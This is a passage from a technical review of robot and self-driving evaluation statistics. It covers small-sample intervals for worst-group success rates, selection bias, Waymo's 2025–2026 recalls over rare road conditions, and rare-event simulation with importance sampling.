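where δ is the acceptable risk and *m* is the number of boundaries. Suppose ρ is 2 cm and there are two walls. With δ at 10%, the robot has to plan to stay 9 cm from each wall. With δ at 1%, it has to stay 28 cm away, which may be impossible in a narrow space.

The penalty discourages crossing the boundary but does not guarantee against it. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose ρ by experiment because its theoretical value depends on the policy they were still training.

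They tested the method on a simulated drone with ten demonstrations of a circle of radius 0.8. The safe region ended at 0.8 in two directions, so the expert's path left no margin there. The ordinary TaSIL policy entered the unsafe region even without disturbances, and adding ℒ<sub>1</sub>-DRAC did not prevent this when there were disturbances. The new policy followed the circle where there was room, but near the boundaries it cut inside the circle, which made it safer there even though it imitated the expert less closely.

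## Measuring the worst group from few trials

Running a policy on a robot reveals failures that a prediction loss can miss, but physical trials are slow, and someone usually has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting. With so few trials in each group, the lowest measured success rate can be far from the true lowest rate.

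### Uncertainty in one success rate

If a policy succeeds in *k* of *n* independent trials, its measured success rate is *p̂* = *k*/*n*, and the standard error of that rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 8 successes in 10, this is 0.126. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 55% to 105%. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the Wilson interval is a better choice for small samples:

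$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, lists the 95% confidence interval for the success rate for every possible result of ten trials. Five successes give an interval of 24% to 76%, eight give 49% to 94%, and ten give 72% to 100%.

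*Memory Without Curation* (2026) instead uses a Bayesian method that treats every success rate as equally likely before updating on the results. For 8 successes in 10 trials, the central 95% of the updated distribution runs from 48% to 94%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test of robot policies, advises at least 100 trials per task when making claims about individual tasks. With 100 trials, the margin narrows to about 10 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%.

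A perfect record is also weak evidence. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues calculate that after 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, or about one in seven. After 50, it could be as high as 5.8%. By the same formula, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. To support a claim about fog, all of those trials have to take place in fog.

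Comparing two policies takes even more trials. Gao and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Doing this for two policies in each of seven domains would take 4,984 trials. At 30 seconds each, that is about 42 hours of robot time, excluding the time needed to reset scenes.

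These calculations assume independent trials. Running four trials from each of ten starting positions gives less information than running forty trials from different positions, because the starting position may largely determine the outcome. In such cases, Gao and colleagues recommend estimating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, runs or sites instead of single trials.

### The lowest of several noisy rates

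If a policy's true success rate is 70% in each of seven domains, each domain's measured rate will be 70% on average. The lowest of the seven measured rates will average less than 70%, because it comes from whichever domain's trials happened to go worst.

| Trials per domain | Expected lowest rate when all seven are truly 70% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 160 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 68% |

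With 40 trials per domain, the gap between the best and worst measured rates would average about 20 points, even though the true rates are equal. The bias grows with the number of domains. With 30 domains of 40 trials each, the expected lowest measured rate is about 55%. A developer who divides the data more finely will therefore tend to measure a lower worst-group rate even if the policy is equally good everywhere.

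Groups with few trials are the most likely to look worst. Suppose six domains have 100 trials each, a rare hazard has 10, and all seven have the same true success rate. The hazard will have the lowest measured success rate about a third of the time, compared with one time in seven if every group had the same number of trials.

The domain with the lowest measured success rate may also not be the weakest one. Suppose the true success rate is 60% in one domain and 70% in each of the other six, again with 40 trials per domain. The weakest domain would have the lowest measured rate, with no ties, in slightly under half of such experiments. In the rest, another domain would tie with it or score lower, and a team using the result to decide where to collect more data could easily choose the wrong domain.

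### Choosing a model by its worst group

Developers introduce a different bias when they test several policies and keep the one whose worst group scores highest. Suppose a team tests ten equally good policies, each with a true success rate of 70% in all seven domains, using 40 trials per domain. Each policy's lowest measured rate averages 60%, but the highest of these ten lowest rates averages 67%. If the team retested the chosen policy on new trials, its lowest rate would average 60%.

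Taking the lowest rate across domains biases the reported score down, and picking the best model biases it up, so the two errors partly cancel here. How much they cancel depends on the numbers of domains, trials and candidate models. With a hundred candidates, the highest of these lowest rates would average slightly above the true 70%.

Selection on noisy scores can also pick a worse model. Group DRO is exposed to this problem because it depends heavily on choosing the right regularisation. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) tested the effect on the Waterbirds photographs, using a method that needs group labels only for choosing settings. As the labelled validation set shrank, worst-group accuracy on the test images fell:

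| Share of the validation set used | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 88.4% |
| 5% | 86.2% |

The full validation set contains 133 waterbirds over land, so a 5% sample would have about seven, and one photograph would change that group's accuracy by 14 points. The loss of 3.6 points is small given how little data remained. Even so, tuning on the smaller labelled sets worked worse than tuning on the full set without group labels.

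A score based on several groups is less sensitive to one group doing badly by chance. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image datasets with up to 400 combinations of subject and artistic style. They tried choosing settings by accuracy on several of the worst groups instead of only the worst one. When there were many groups, this improved final accuracy in the single worst group. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) considers similar alternatives, such as the accuracy of the group at the 10th percentile.

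These scores are still biased. In the seven-domain example, the three lowest rates would average about 64%. The scores are more useful for choosing a model than for reporting how safe it is.

### Which robot results survive

Hejna and colleagues ran each policy trained on a quarter of the RT-X data through ten trials on each of four tasks. The policies' average success rates of 82.5%, 52.5% and 37.5% therefore correspond to 33, 21 and 15 successes in 40 trials.

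| Weights used to choose the data | Successes | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-Mix | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 68–91% |
| Experts | 21 of 40 | 52.5% | 37–67% |
| Uniform | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 24–53% |

Re-Mix leads the experts' weights by 30 points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 49, which excludes zero. The interval for the experts' lead over uniform sampling runs from about −7 to 37 points, so that lead could be due to chance. In other figures from the same experiment, uniform sampling is ahead, at 38% against 33% for the experts' weights.

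Hejna and colleagues also report that Re-Mix lost only 2.5 points when they discarded three-quarters of the data. That loss is one trial in 40, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The tie with uniform sampling on the full Bridge dataset is also uncertain. With only 20 trials each, a true difference of 20 points in either direction could have produced it.

A simulated test in the same paper gives more evidence for Re-Mix. The domains were six human operators of differing skill, who demonstrated fitting a square nut onto a peg. With half of the data, the policy succeeded in 77 of 100 trials using Re-Mix's weights and 53 using uniform weights. With a quarter of the data, the results were 59 and 39. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance in the trials, but a second training run could give different results.

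Re-Mix's higher average is well supported, but its gains on single tasks, including the weakest, are less certain. On the full RT-X data, its largest gain over uniform sampling was with an unfamiliar cup, where it succeeded in 7 trials of 10 instead of 1. If the two policies were equally good, the probability of a difference at least that large would be about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. But the cup was singled out because it had the largest gain of six tasks, so the test needs a stricter threshold. A common correction divides the usual 0.05 by six, which gives about 0.008, and the cup result does not meet it.

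*ProMix* reports 95% intervals over five training runs for its averages, such as 76.2% ± 0.7, but none for the worst domain. It also doesn't state how many trials each domain had. If its 15 test tasks are spread across all seven domains, a typical domain has two tasks, or 40 trials per training run and 200 over all five. If each domain has its own 15 tasks, it has 1,500 trials over the five runs. The published rates fit 1,500 better, since 51.4% of 200 trials would be 102.8 successes.

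The table gives approximate 95% margins for both cases. These margins assume independent trials and ignore the bias from taking the minimum, so they are probably too narrow.

| Comparison of worst-domain success | Difference in points | Margin with 200 trials | Margin with 1,500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix above uniform mixing | 17.1 | ±9.5 | ±3.5 |
| ProMix above its version without the entropy term | 19.8 | ±9.5 | ±3.5 |
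| ProMix above Re-Mix | 3.1 | ±9.2 | ±3.4 |
| Uniform mixing above the version without the entropy term | 2.7 | ±9.8 | ±3.6 |

ProMix's large gain over uniform mixing and the benefit of its entropy term hold in both cases. Its lead over Re-Mix in the worst domain does not, and neither does the apparent finding that ProMix without the entropy term performs worse in the worst domain than equal weights.

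ProMix appears to reduce performance on table wiping and mug manipulation, but this is less certain. The drop of about 5.6 points in their combined average would be clear evidence of a decline if each domain had 1,500 trials, but borderline if each had 200.

In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) tested real-robot policies with 30 trials on each of three tasks, first in familiar conditions and then with a different tablecloth, dimmer light and new object positions. They argue that their method's lead over PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, grows in the unfamiliar conditions. With one starting model, the lead grew from 3.3 to 4.4 percentage points, or from three successes to four out of 90 trials. With the other, it grew from one success to five. The margins of error are more than 10 points, so these results do not show that the method's lead is larger in unfamiliar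 conditions.

*DreamAvoid* (2026) reports 40 trials for each of four tasks, with a Wilson interval for each task. Its test for comparing methods looks at success rates within each task and then combines the results, so that a difference between tasks is not mistaken for a difference between methods. Even with 40 trials per task, the ranking of tasks is uncertain. The base policy succeeded in 25 of 40 trials at putting a sleeve on a cup (47–76%) and in 19 of 40 at plugging in a charger (33–63%), and these intervals overlap widely.

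### Separate trials for selection and reporting

A team can remove the selection bias by choosing a model on one set of trials, then testing only that model on a new set and reporting the new result. It can compare as many models as it likes on the first set. Gao and colleagues warn that repeatedly choosing saved versions of a policy by their test results biases the reported score.

The first set of trials can use a simulator instead of the real robot. Gao and colleagues describe SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces the look of real test scenes. Across six versions of policies for a Google robot, success in simulation had an average correlation of 0.924 with success on the real robot, compared with only 0.308 for prediction error on demonstrations. Where such a simulator exists, a team can use it to choose a model and save the physical trials for the report.

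Splitting the trials also helps with the bias of the minimum. Evaluators can use one half to find the domain with the lowest rate and the other half to measure that domain again. In the example with seven equal domains, the second measurement would average 70%, the true rate. The estimate is noisier, however, and if the chosen domain is not the true worst, its rate will be higher than the true minimum.

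### Intervals that cover every group

With a separate 95% interval for each of the seven groups in the table, the chance that at least one interval misses its true rate is 1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 30%, if the groups are independent. To limit this chance to 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error of 5% by the number of groups, which here raises *z* in the Wilson formula from 1.96 to 2.69.

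If all the corrected intervals contain their true rates, the lowest true rate must lie between the lowest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Suppose the worst of seven domains has 24 successes in 40 trials and the others have more. Its ordinary interval is 45% to 74%, and its corrected interval is 39% to 78%. The lowest true rate then lies within the corrected interval with at least 95% confidence, whichever domain it belongs to.

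The correction also raises the upper limit on the failure rate when a domain has no failures. If each of the seven domains passes all 20 of its trials, the limit for each rises from 13.9% to about 22%.

### Measuring how much the groups differ

Before naming a worst group, a team can check whether the groups differ at all. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of the differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates, are too high on average. They correct one measure, the variance between the groups. For *K* groups whose rates have standard errors σ<sub>k</sub>,

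$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

The last term is sampling noise, so the correction subtracts an estimate of it. In the example of seven equal domains with 40 trials each, noise alone produces a standard deviation of about 7 points, and subtracting the estimated noise variance leaves zero on average.

An interval for the corrected variance is harder to calculate. A bootstrap redraws the observed trials at random, with replacement, and repeats the calculation many times. The observed rates already contain noise and redrawing the trials adds more, so Lum and colleagues subtract both amounts. They tested this method on simulated data with 100 groups of 50 people. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

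| True rates | No correction | Subtracting the noise once | Subtracting both amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups 80% | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Spread from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

On census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that an income classifier's true positive rate differed by race and by age, but the intervals included zero after the double correction.

This method corrects the variance but not the minimum. Bootstrapping the minimum directly would repeat the original mistake. In the seven-domain example, the redrawn minimum would average about 56%, which is further from the true 70% than the measured 60% is.

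### Pooling related groups

Estimates for small groups can draw on data from similar groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) divided samples of 5,000 hospital records from diabetes patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. In one sample, only six patients were Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

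Their method predicts each group's rate from its attributes. If *Z*<sub>a</sub> is the measured rate of group *a*, σ<sub>a</sub> its standard error and φ<sup>a</sup> a list of the group's features, the method chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi^a - Z_a\right)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|_1$$

The features include an indicator for every race, age band and gender, and one for every combination. The model reproduces the measured rates when λ is zero and gives every group the same average when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues set λ by cross-validation, so a combination keeps its own coefficient only if the data support it. For a robot, the estimate for fog at night could draw on data from fog by day and from clear nights.

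The method's estimates were much more accurate than the measured rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older methods that pull noisy rates towards the average did about as well, but Herlihy and colleagues know of no standard way to calculate intervals for them.

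Empirical Bayes, one of the older methods, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the domains average 70%, their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and one domain's measured rate is 55% after 40 trials. The sampling variance is about 52 and the variance between domains is 25, both in squared points, so the estimate keeps 25/(25 + 52), or about a third, of the 15-point shortfall, which puts it at about 65%. If the 55% came from 400 trials, the estimate would be about 58%.

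This adjustment is correct on average but risky for a hazard unlike the others. If the true rate really is 55%, the pooled estimate makes the robot look 10 points safer than it is. Fog at night could be far worse than expected from fog or darkness alone, and the regression might not detect this from a handful of trials. The tests by Herlihy and colleagues covered patient records and speech recognition, where errors may vary more smoothly between groups than robot failures do.

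### Stopping a comparison early

Running a fixed number of trials is wasteful when one policy is much better than the other. But Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulations that checking an ordinary significance test after every trial, and stopping at the first positive result, produces false positives far more often than the stated rate.

The STEP method allows a team to check results repeatedly during testing. The team chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-positive rate in advance. STEP divides the allowed false-positive risk evenly among the trials. For each trial, it then calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping, assuming the hardest case, in which the two policies are equally good. If the counts never reach a stopping point, the test ends without a decision.

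| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy or condition | Trials used by STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, one policy with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on plate, one policy with different amounts of clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Carrot on plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
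| Simulated cube stacking, two policies | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The spill test compares one policy under two groups of conditions, and eight trials in each group were enough to show a very large gap. The carrot tests show the method's limits, since 100 trials were too few to settle differences of 8 and 9 points. Cube stacking needed 225 trials per policy, about 32% fewer than the better of two earlier sequential methods needed. Distinguishing failure rates of 0% and 3% would be about as hard, since it is the cube-stacking comparison with success and failure exchanged, but tail failures are often much rarer than 3%.

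When there are several groups, the team also has to divide the false-positive rate among the comparisons. Simulation may reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, with the aim of producing valid confidence intervals. Its intervals are for average performance over a range of environments, so a team interested in the worst group would need a separate interval for each group.

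### Testing the worst subpopulation

All of these methods require a list of groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) tests a finished model on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. The user chooses only the attributes *Z* that can define it, such as rain intensity, light level and speed. The worst-case loss *W* is the CVaR at α of μ(*Z*), the model's expected loss for cases with those attributes.

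Averaging the loss over cases with the same attributes makes the measure useful for trials that record only success or failure. It can distinguish the two earlier policies that had equal CVaR, one of which failed in 2% of trials in all conditions and the other in every foggy trial. If *Z* includes fog and α is 1%, *W* is 2% for the first policy and 100% for the second.

The function μ is unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate it. They divide the data into several parts and hold out each in turn. On the remaining parts, they train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes, and they use its predictions to find the worst fraction α of the held-out cases. Because the predictions may be wrong, they add a correction:

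$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{\tau}(Z_i)\left(\ell_i - \hat{\mu}(Z_i)\right)$$

Here τ̂ is 1/α for cases in the predicted worst region and 0 for the others, *n* is the number of held-out cases and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the actual loss. If the model predicts a 20% failure rate in that region and the robot fails in 30% of the trials there, the correction adds about 10 percentage points. The final estimate is the average over the parts, and its confidence interval is accurate for large samples.

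A developer can also set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the model stays within it. If that α is 5%, the model's loss is acceptable on every subpopulation that the chosen attributes can define and that has at least a 5% share.

The method suits driving logs or large simulations better than small physical tests. With 300 trials and α at 5%, the worst region would contain only 15 trials. It also cannot find a weakness that depends on something nobody recorded, such as water on the road.

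### A procedure for reporting a worst group

A team that wants to report a worst-group success rate could proceed as follows:

1. Before testing, write down the groups, the definition of success, the number of trials in each group and the rule for stopping. Record collisions separately from slow or incomplete attempts.
2. Choose the model and its settings using other data, such as a simulator or an earlier set of trials.
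3. Set the number of trials by the claim. A claim that failures in fog are below 1% needs at least 299 clean trials in fog. A comparison of 60% with 70% needs about 356 trials per policy in each group, and more after correcting for several groups.
4. Use varied starting conditions, and give each policy the same ones. Matched trials can make a comparison more precise, because an unusually hard starting position then affects both policies.
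5. Publish the number of successes and trials for every group and every training run, including groups that did well. State whether the lowest rate is the minimum of the averages over training runs or the average of each run's minimum.
6. Give the lowest rate with an interval corrected for the number of groups. If a pooled estimate is available, print it beside the measured rate.
7. List every group that could be the worst. If the lowest of seven domains has 24 successes in 40, a two-proportion test corrected for all 21 pairs of domains cannot separate it from any domain with 35 or fewer.
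8. To claim that a method helps the worst group, compare the two policies within each group. Comparing one policy's lowest rate with the other's can mean comparing two different tasks, and it can hide a group that became worse.

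## Finding dangerous conditions that the data lack

A worst-group success rate covers only the groups on the evaluators' list. A robot may also meet a condition that appears in neither its trials nor its training data. Neither group DRO nor Duchi and Namkoong's method can prepare it for that condition, so developers have to search for such conditions in other ways or keep the robot away from them.

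### Why reweighting cannot cover an absent condition

Both methods train a model on a weighted sum of its losses on the *n* recorded examples:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

In group DRO, each example in group *g* has the weight *q*<sub>g</sub>/*n*<sub>g</sub>. In Duchi and Namkoong's method, example *i* has the weight *r*<sub>i</sub>/*n*, where *r*<sub>i</sub> is its factor in the worst-case distribution. Such weights can raise a rare condition's share of the total from 0.01% to 1%, but a condition without examples adds nothing to the weighted sum of losses, whatever the weights.

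Suppose two driving policies steer and brake identically on every recorded frame, but one stops at deep water and the other drives in. If the data contain no deep water, both policies have the same loss under every weighting, so the objective does not favour the one that stops.

The exception is a new condition that is a mixture of known ones, because the expected loss on a mixture cannot exceed the worst-group loss. If a policy has a worst-group loss of 0.3, its expected loss is at most 0.3 in a new city where 50% of days are dry, 30% rainy and 20% foggy. This holds only if each kind of day looks as it did in the old city.

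Mixing two groups of data in any proportion does not produce examples that combine their conditions. For example, a dataset can contain rainy days and clear nights but no frames of headlights reflected on a wet road at night, and mixing the two groups cannot add any.

Many new conditions are partly familiar. If a fraction δ of the new cases fall outside the recorded groups, and no loss exceeds *B*, then

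$$L_{\text{new}} \;\le\; (1-\delta)\,\max_g L_g + \delta B$$

If the worst-group loss is 0.3, δ is 5% and *B* is 10, the limit is 0.285 + 0.5 = 0.785. Lowering the worst-group loss to 0.2 reduces the limit only to 0.69, because most of the limit comes from the unfamiliar 5%.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has issued several recalls over particular road conditions despite a good average safety record. Public reports do not show whether it trains with group DRO, so the recalls are not a test of the method. But they help distinguish real failures caused by missing data from those with other causes.

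| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Over 3,000 | Stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing | Software update |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for water, then drove in | Weather and map limits at first |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones at speed | Software update and operational changes |
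| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving for now |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped | Software update |

Waymo owns the cars, so it can carry out a recall by changing their software or the rules on where they drive. It reports each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

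On April 20, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which gives Waymo's account, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, and slowed but kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

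The same day, Waymo limited driving at times and in places where faster roads were likely to flood. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report. The first limits were apparently not enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

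Waymo's researchers had already included flooded roads in the search rules for WOD-E2E, and the car detected the flood. Its error was to keep driving. Training on more floods might have corrected that, but the filing does not describe the training data or explain why the car continued.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events that led to the June recall. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo found that its system sometimes failed to recognise the zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on June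 25.

The problem returned within months. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction. Waymo replied that its cars' recent encounters with California construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway service in other states.

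Waymo issued the hand-signal recall after a collision at an intersection. One of its cars had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. If the car could no longer see the officer, the right action depended on an earlier signal, so giving more weight to frames that show hand signals might not have helped. Waymo completed a software update on November 6.

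The school-bus failures happened because Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the way and drive on. More examples of school buses would not necessarily correct this conflict between waiting for a bus and staying out of its way.

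Regulators are now asking whether the fix for this known condition worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

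The failure behind an older recall looks more like a gap in what the system had learned. Between 2022 and 2024, the software sometimes failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes. Waymo corrected this with a software update before recalling 1,212 vehicles in 2025, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Training on more examples of such barriers, or giving them more weight, could plausibly help with such errors.

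Waymo's overall safety record is much better than its recalls suggest. The company reports that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo has since raised its figure for serious-injury crashes to 95%. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling.

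A system can have these averages and still have serious weaknesses in rare conditions. None of the closed-lane incidents ended in a collision, so they do not appear in crash statistics. A safety team that counted only crashes would not have noticed the problem until a car hit a worker.

### The arithmetic of rare exposure

Liu and Feng define the curse of rarity as a situation in which the important events are so unlikely that most data contain little information about them. They estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would drive about 100 million miles on average between fatal crashes. Some commentators want self-driving cars to be up to 100 times safer than human drivers.

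According to NHTSA figures from late 2025, Waymo's fleet drove 2 million miles a week. The table uses that mileage to show how often a death would be expected if the cars had the same fatality rate as human drivers, and how long the fleet would have to drive without a death to rule out a given fatality rate with 95% confidence.

| Goal | Miles | Time at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Expect one fatal crash at the human rate | 100 million | 50 weeks |
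| Rule out the human rate | 300 million | 3 years |
| Rule out one-hundredth of the human rate | 30 billion | 290 years |

A larger fleet would shorten these times. But every major software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because the new version may behave differently.

The same calculation applies to a single hazard. If a car encounters a flooded high-speed road once in a million miles, the fleet encounters two a week. A policy that drives into 10% of these floods would do so about once every five weeks. Engineers could then release a fix within days, but showing that it had reduced the failure rate to below 1% would take 299 floods without a failure, or almost three years.

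Hazards can also be individually rare but collectively common. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring once in 10 million miles on average. A dataset of 10 million miles has a probability of *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%, of missing any particular kind, so about 370 kinds will be absent. A car will meet one of the absent kinds about once every 27,000 miles, and a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will meet about 74 a week. Ten times as much data would probably include all 1,000 kinds, but it would still miss many hazards that are ten times rarer.

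The problem is harder because conditions combine. Liu and Feng point out that the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of every other road user can all vary at once. They also argue that a set of critical events should include near misses as well as crashes, because the model has to learn both from actions that avoided a crash and from those that caused one. Near misses are more common than crashes, but someone still has to identify them among millions of miles of ordinary driving.

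### Estimating the probability of an accident in simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous situations that no car has recorded. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used one to estimate how often a driving policy gets into danger. Namkoong and Duchi were among the researchers. Their target is

$$p_\gamma = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big)$$

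Here *X* is a simulated traffic situation and *P*<sub>0</sub> is the base distribution, which models how often each situation occurs in ordinary traffic. The function *f* gives the shortest time to collision during the run, and γ is the threshold for danger.

The obvious method is to draw situations from *P*<sub>0</sub> and count the dangerous runs. Estimating *p*<sub>γ</sub> with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(*p*<sub>γ</sub>ε²) runs. If one run in 100,000 is dangerous, a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs.

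Importance sampling reduces that number. It draws situations from another distribution, *P*<sub>θ</sub>, in which danger is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each dangerous run:

$$\hat{p}_\gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(X_i)}{p_\theta(X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i) \le \gamma\}$$

The last factor is 1 for a dangerous run and 0 for any other. The fraction before it compares how likely the situation is under the two distributions.

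For example, suppose a car approaches fast from behind in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary runs, and 1% of those runs become dangerous. The true probability of danger is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. If the simulator includes the fast car in half of its runs, 10,000 runs will contain about 50 dangerous ones. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true probability. With ordinary sampling, 10,000 runs would probably contain no dangerous ones.

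Engineers rarely know in advance which situations to make more common. O'Kelly and colleagues find them with an adaptive search called the cross-entropy method:

1. Run the policy in several thousand situations drawn from the current *P*<sub>θ</sub>, which starts close to ordinary traffic.
2. Find the 1% of runs with the shortest times to collision, even if none of them is below the threshold γ.
3. Change θ so that situations like those become more likely, with a correction for how likely each one is in ordinary traffic.
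4. Repeat, which gradually moves the search towards more dangerous situations.
5. Draw a new set of runs from the best *P*<sub>θ</sub> and use them for the estimate.

The test simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of freeway in California. The behaviour of five of them came from recorded highway traffic. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a policy that used laser range measurements instead of camera images.

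| Threshold γ | Ordinary sampling, 1.3 million runs | Ordinary sampling, 100,000 runs | Adaptive sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Adaptive sampling was more precise for the rarest events but had no advantage at the highest threshold. At 0.19, its estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below the long run's estimate. That could be chance, but importance sampling can also underestimate the danger if it rarely samples one type of accident.

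O'Kelly and colleagues report that adaptive sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling in their experiments. They compared equal numbers of runs but didn't count those used in the search, which took 500,000 for the laser-based policy. If those are counted, ordinary sampling could have reached the same precision at the 0.14 threshold with fewer runs. For a policy that used camera images, the search took only 20,000 runs, and the resulting distribution produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling.

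The adaptive search put the test car in situations where other vehicles boxed it in and cars approached from behind about 20% faster. It could not have found a flood, because the simulation varied only the vehicles' positions, angles, speeds and driving habits. As with EPOpt, the designers' choice of conditions limits the result.

The probability also depends on *P*<sub>0</sub>. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the simulated ones, the estimate for cut-in accidents will be about ten times too low. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if *P*<sub>0</sub> can be estimated, but add that the search can still find dangerous situations when *P*<sub>0</sub> is inaccurate. Liu and Feng also warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most such tests therefore cover short scenes with few road users.

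Simulated failures can still help with training. An engineer can add a simulated situation to the data with the correct action. If there are enough examples, the engineer can make them a group, which group DRO can then reweight.

### Searching for a failure boundary

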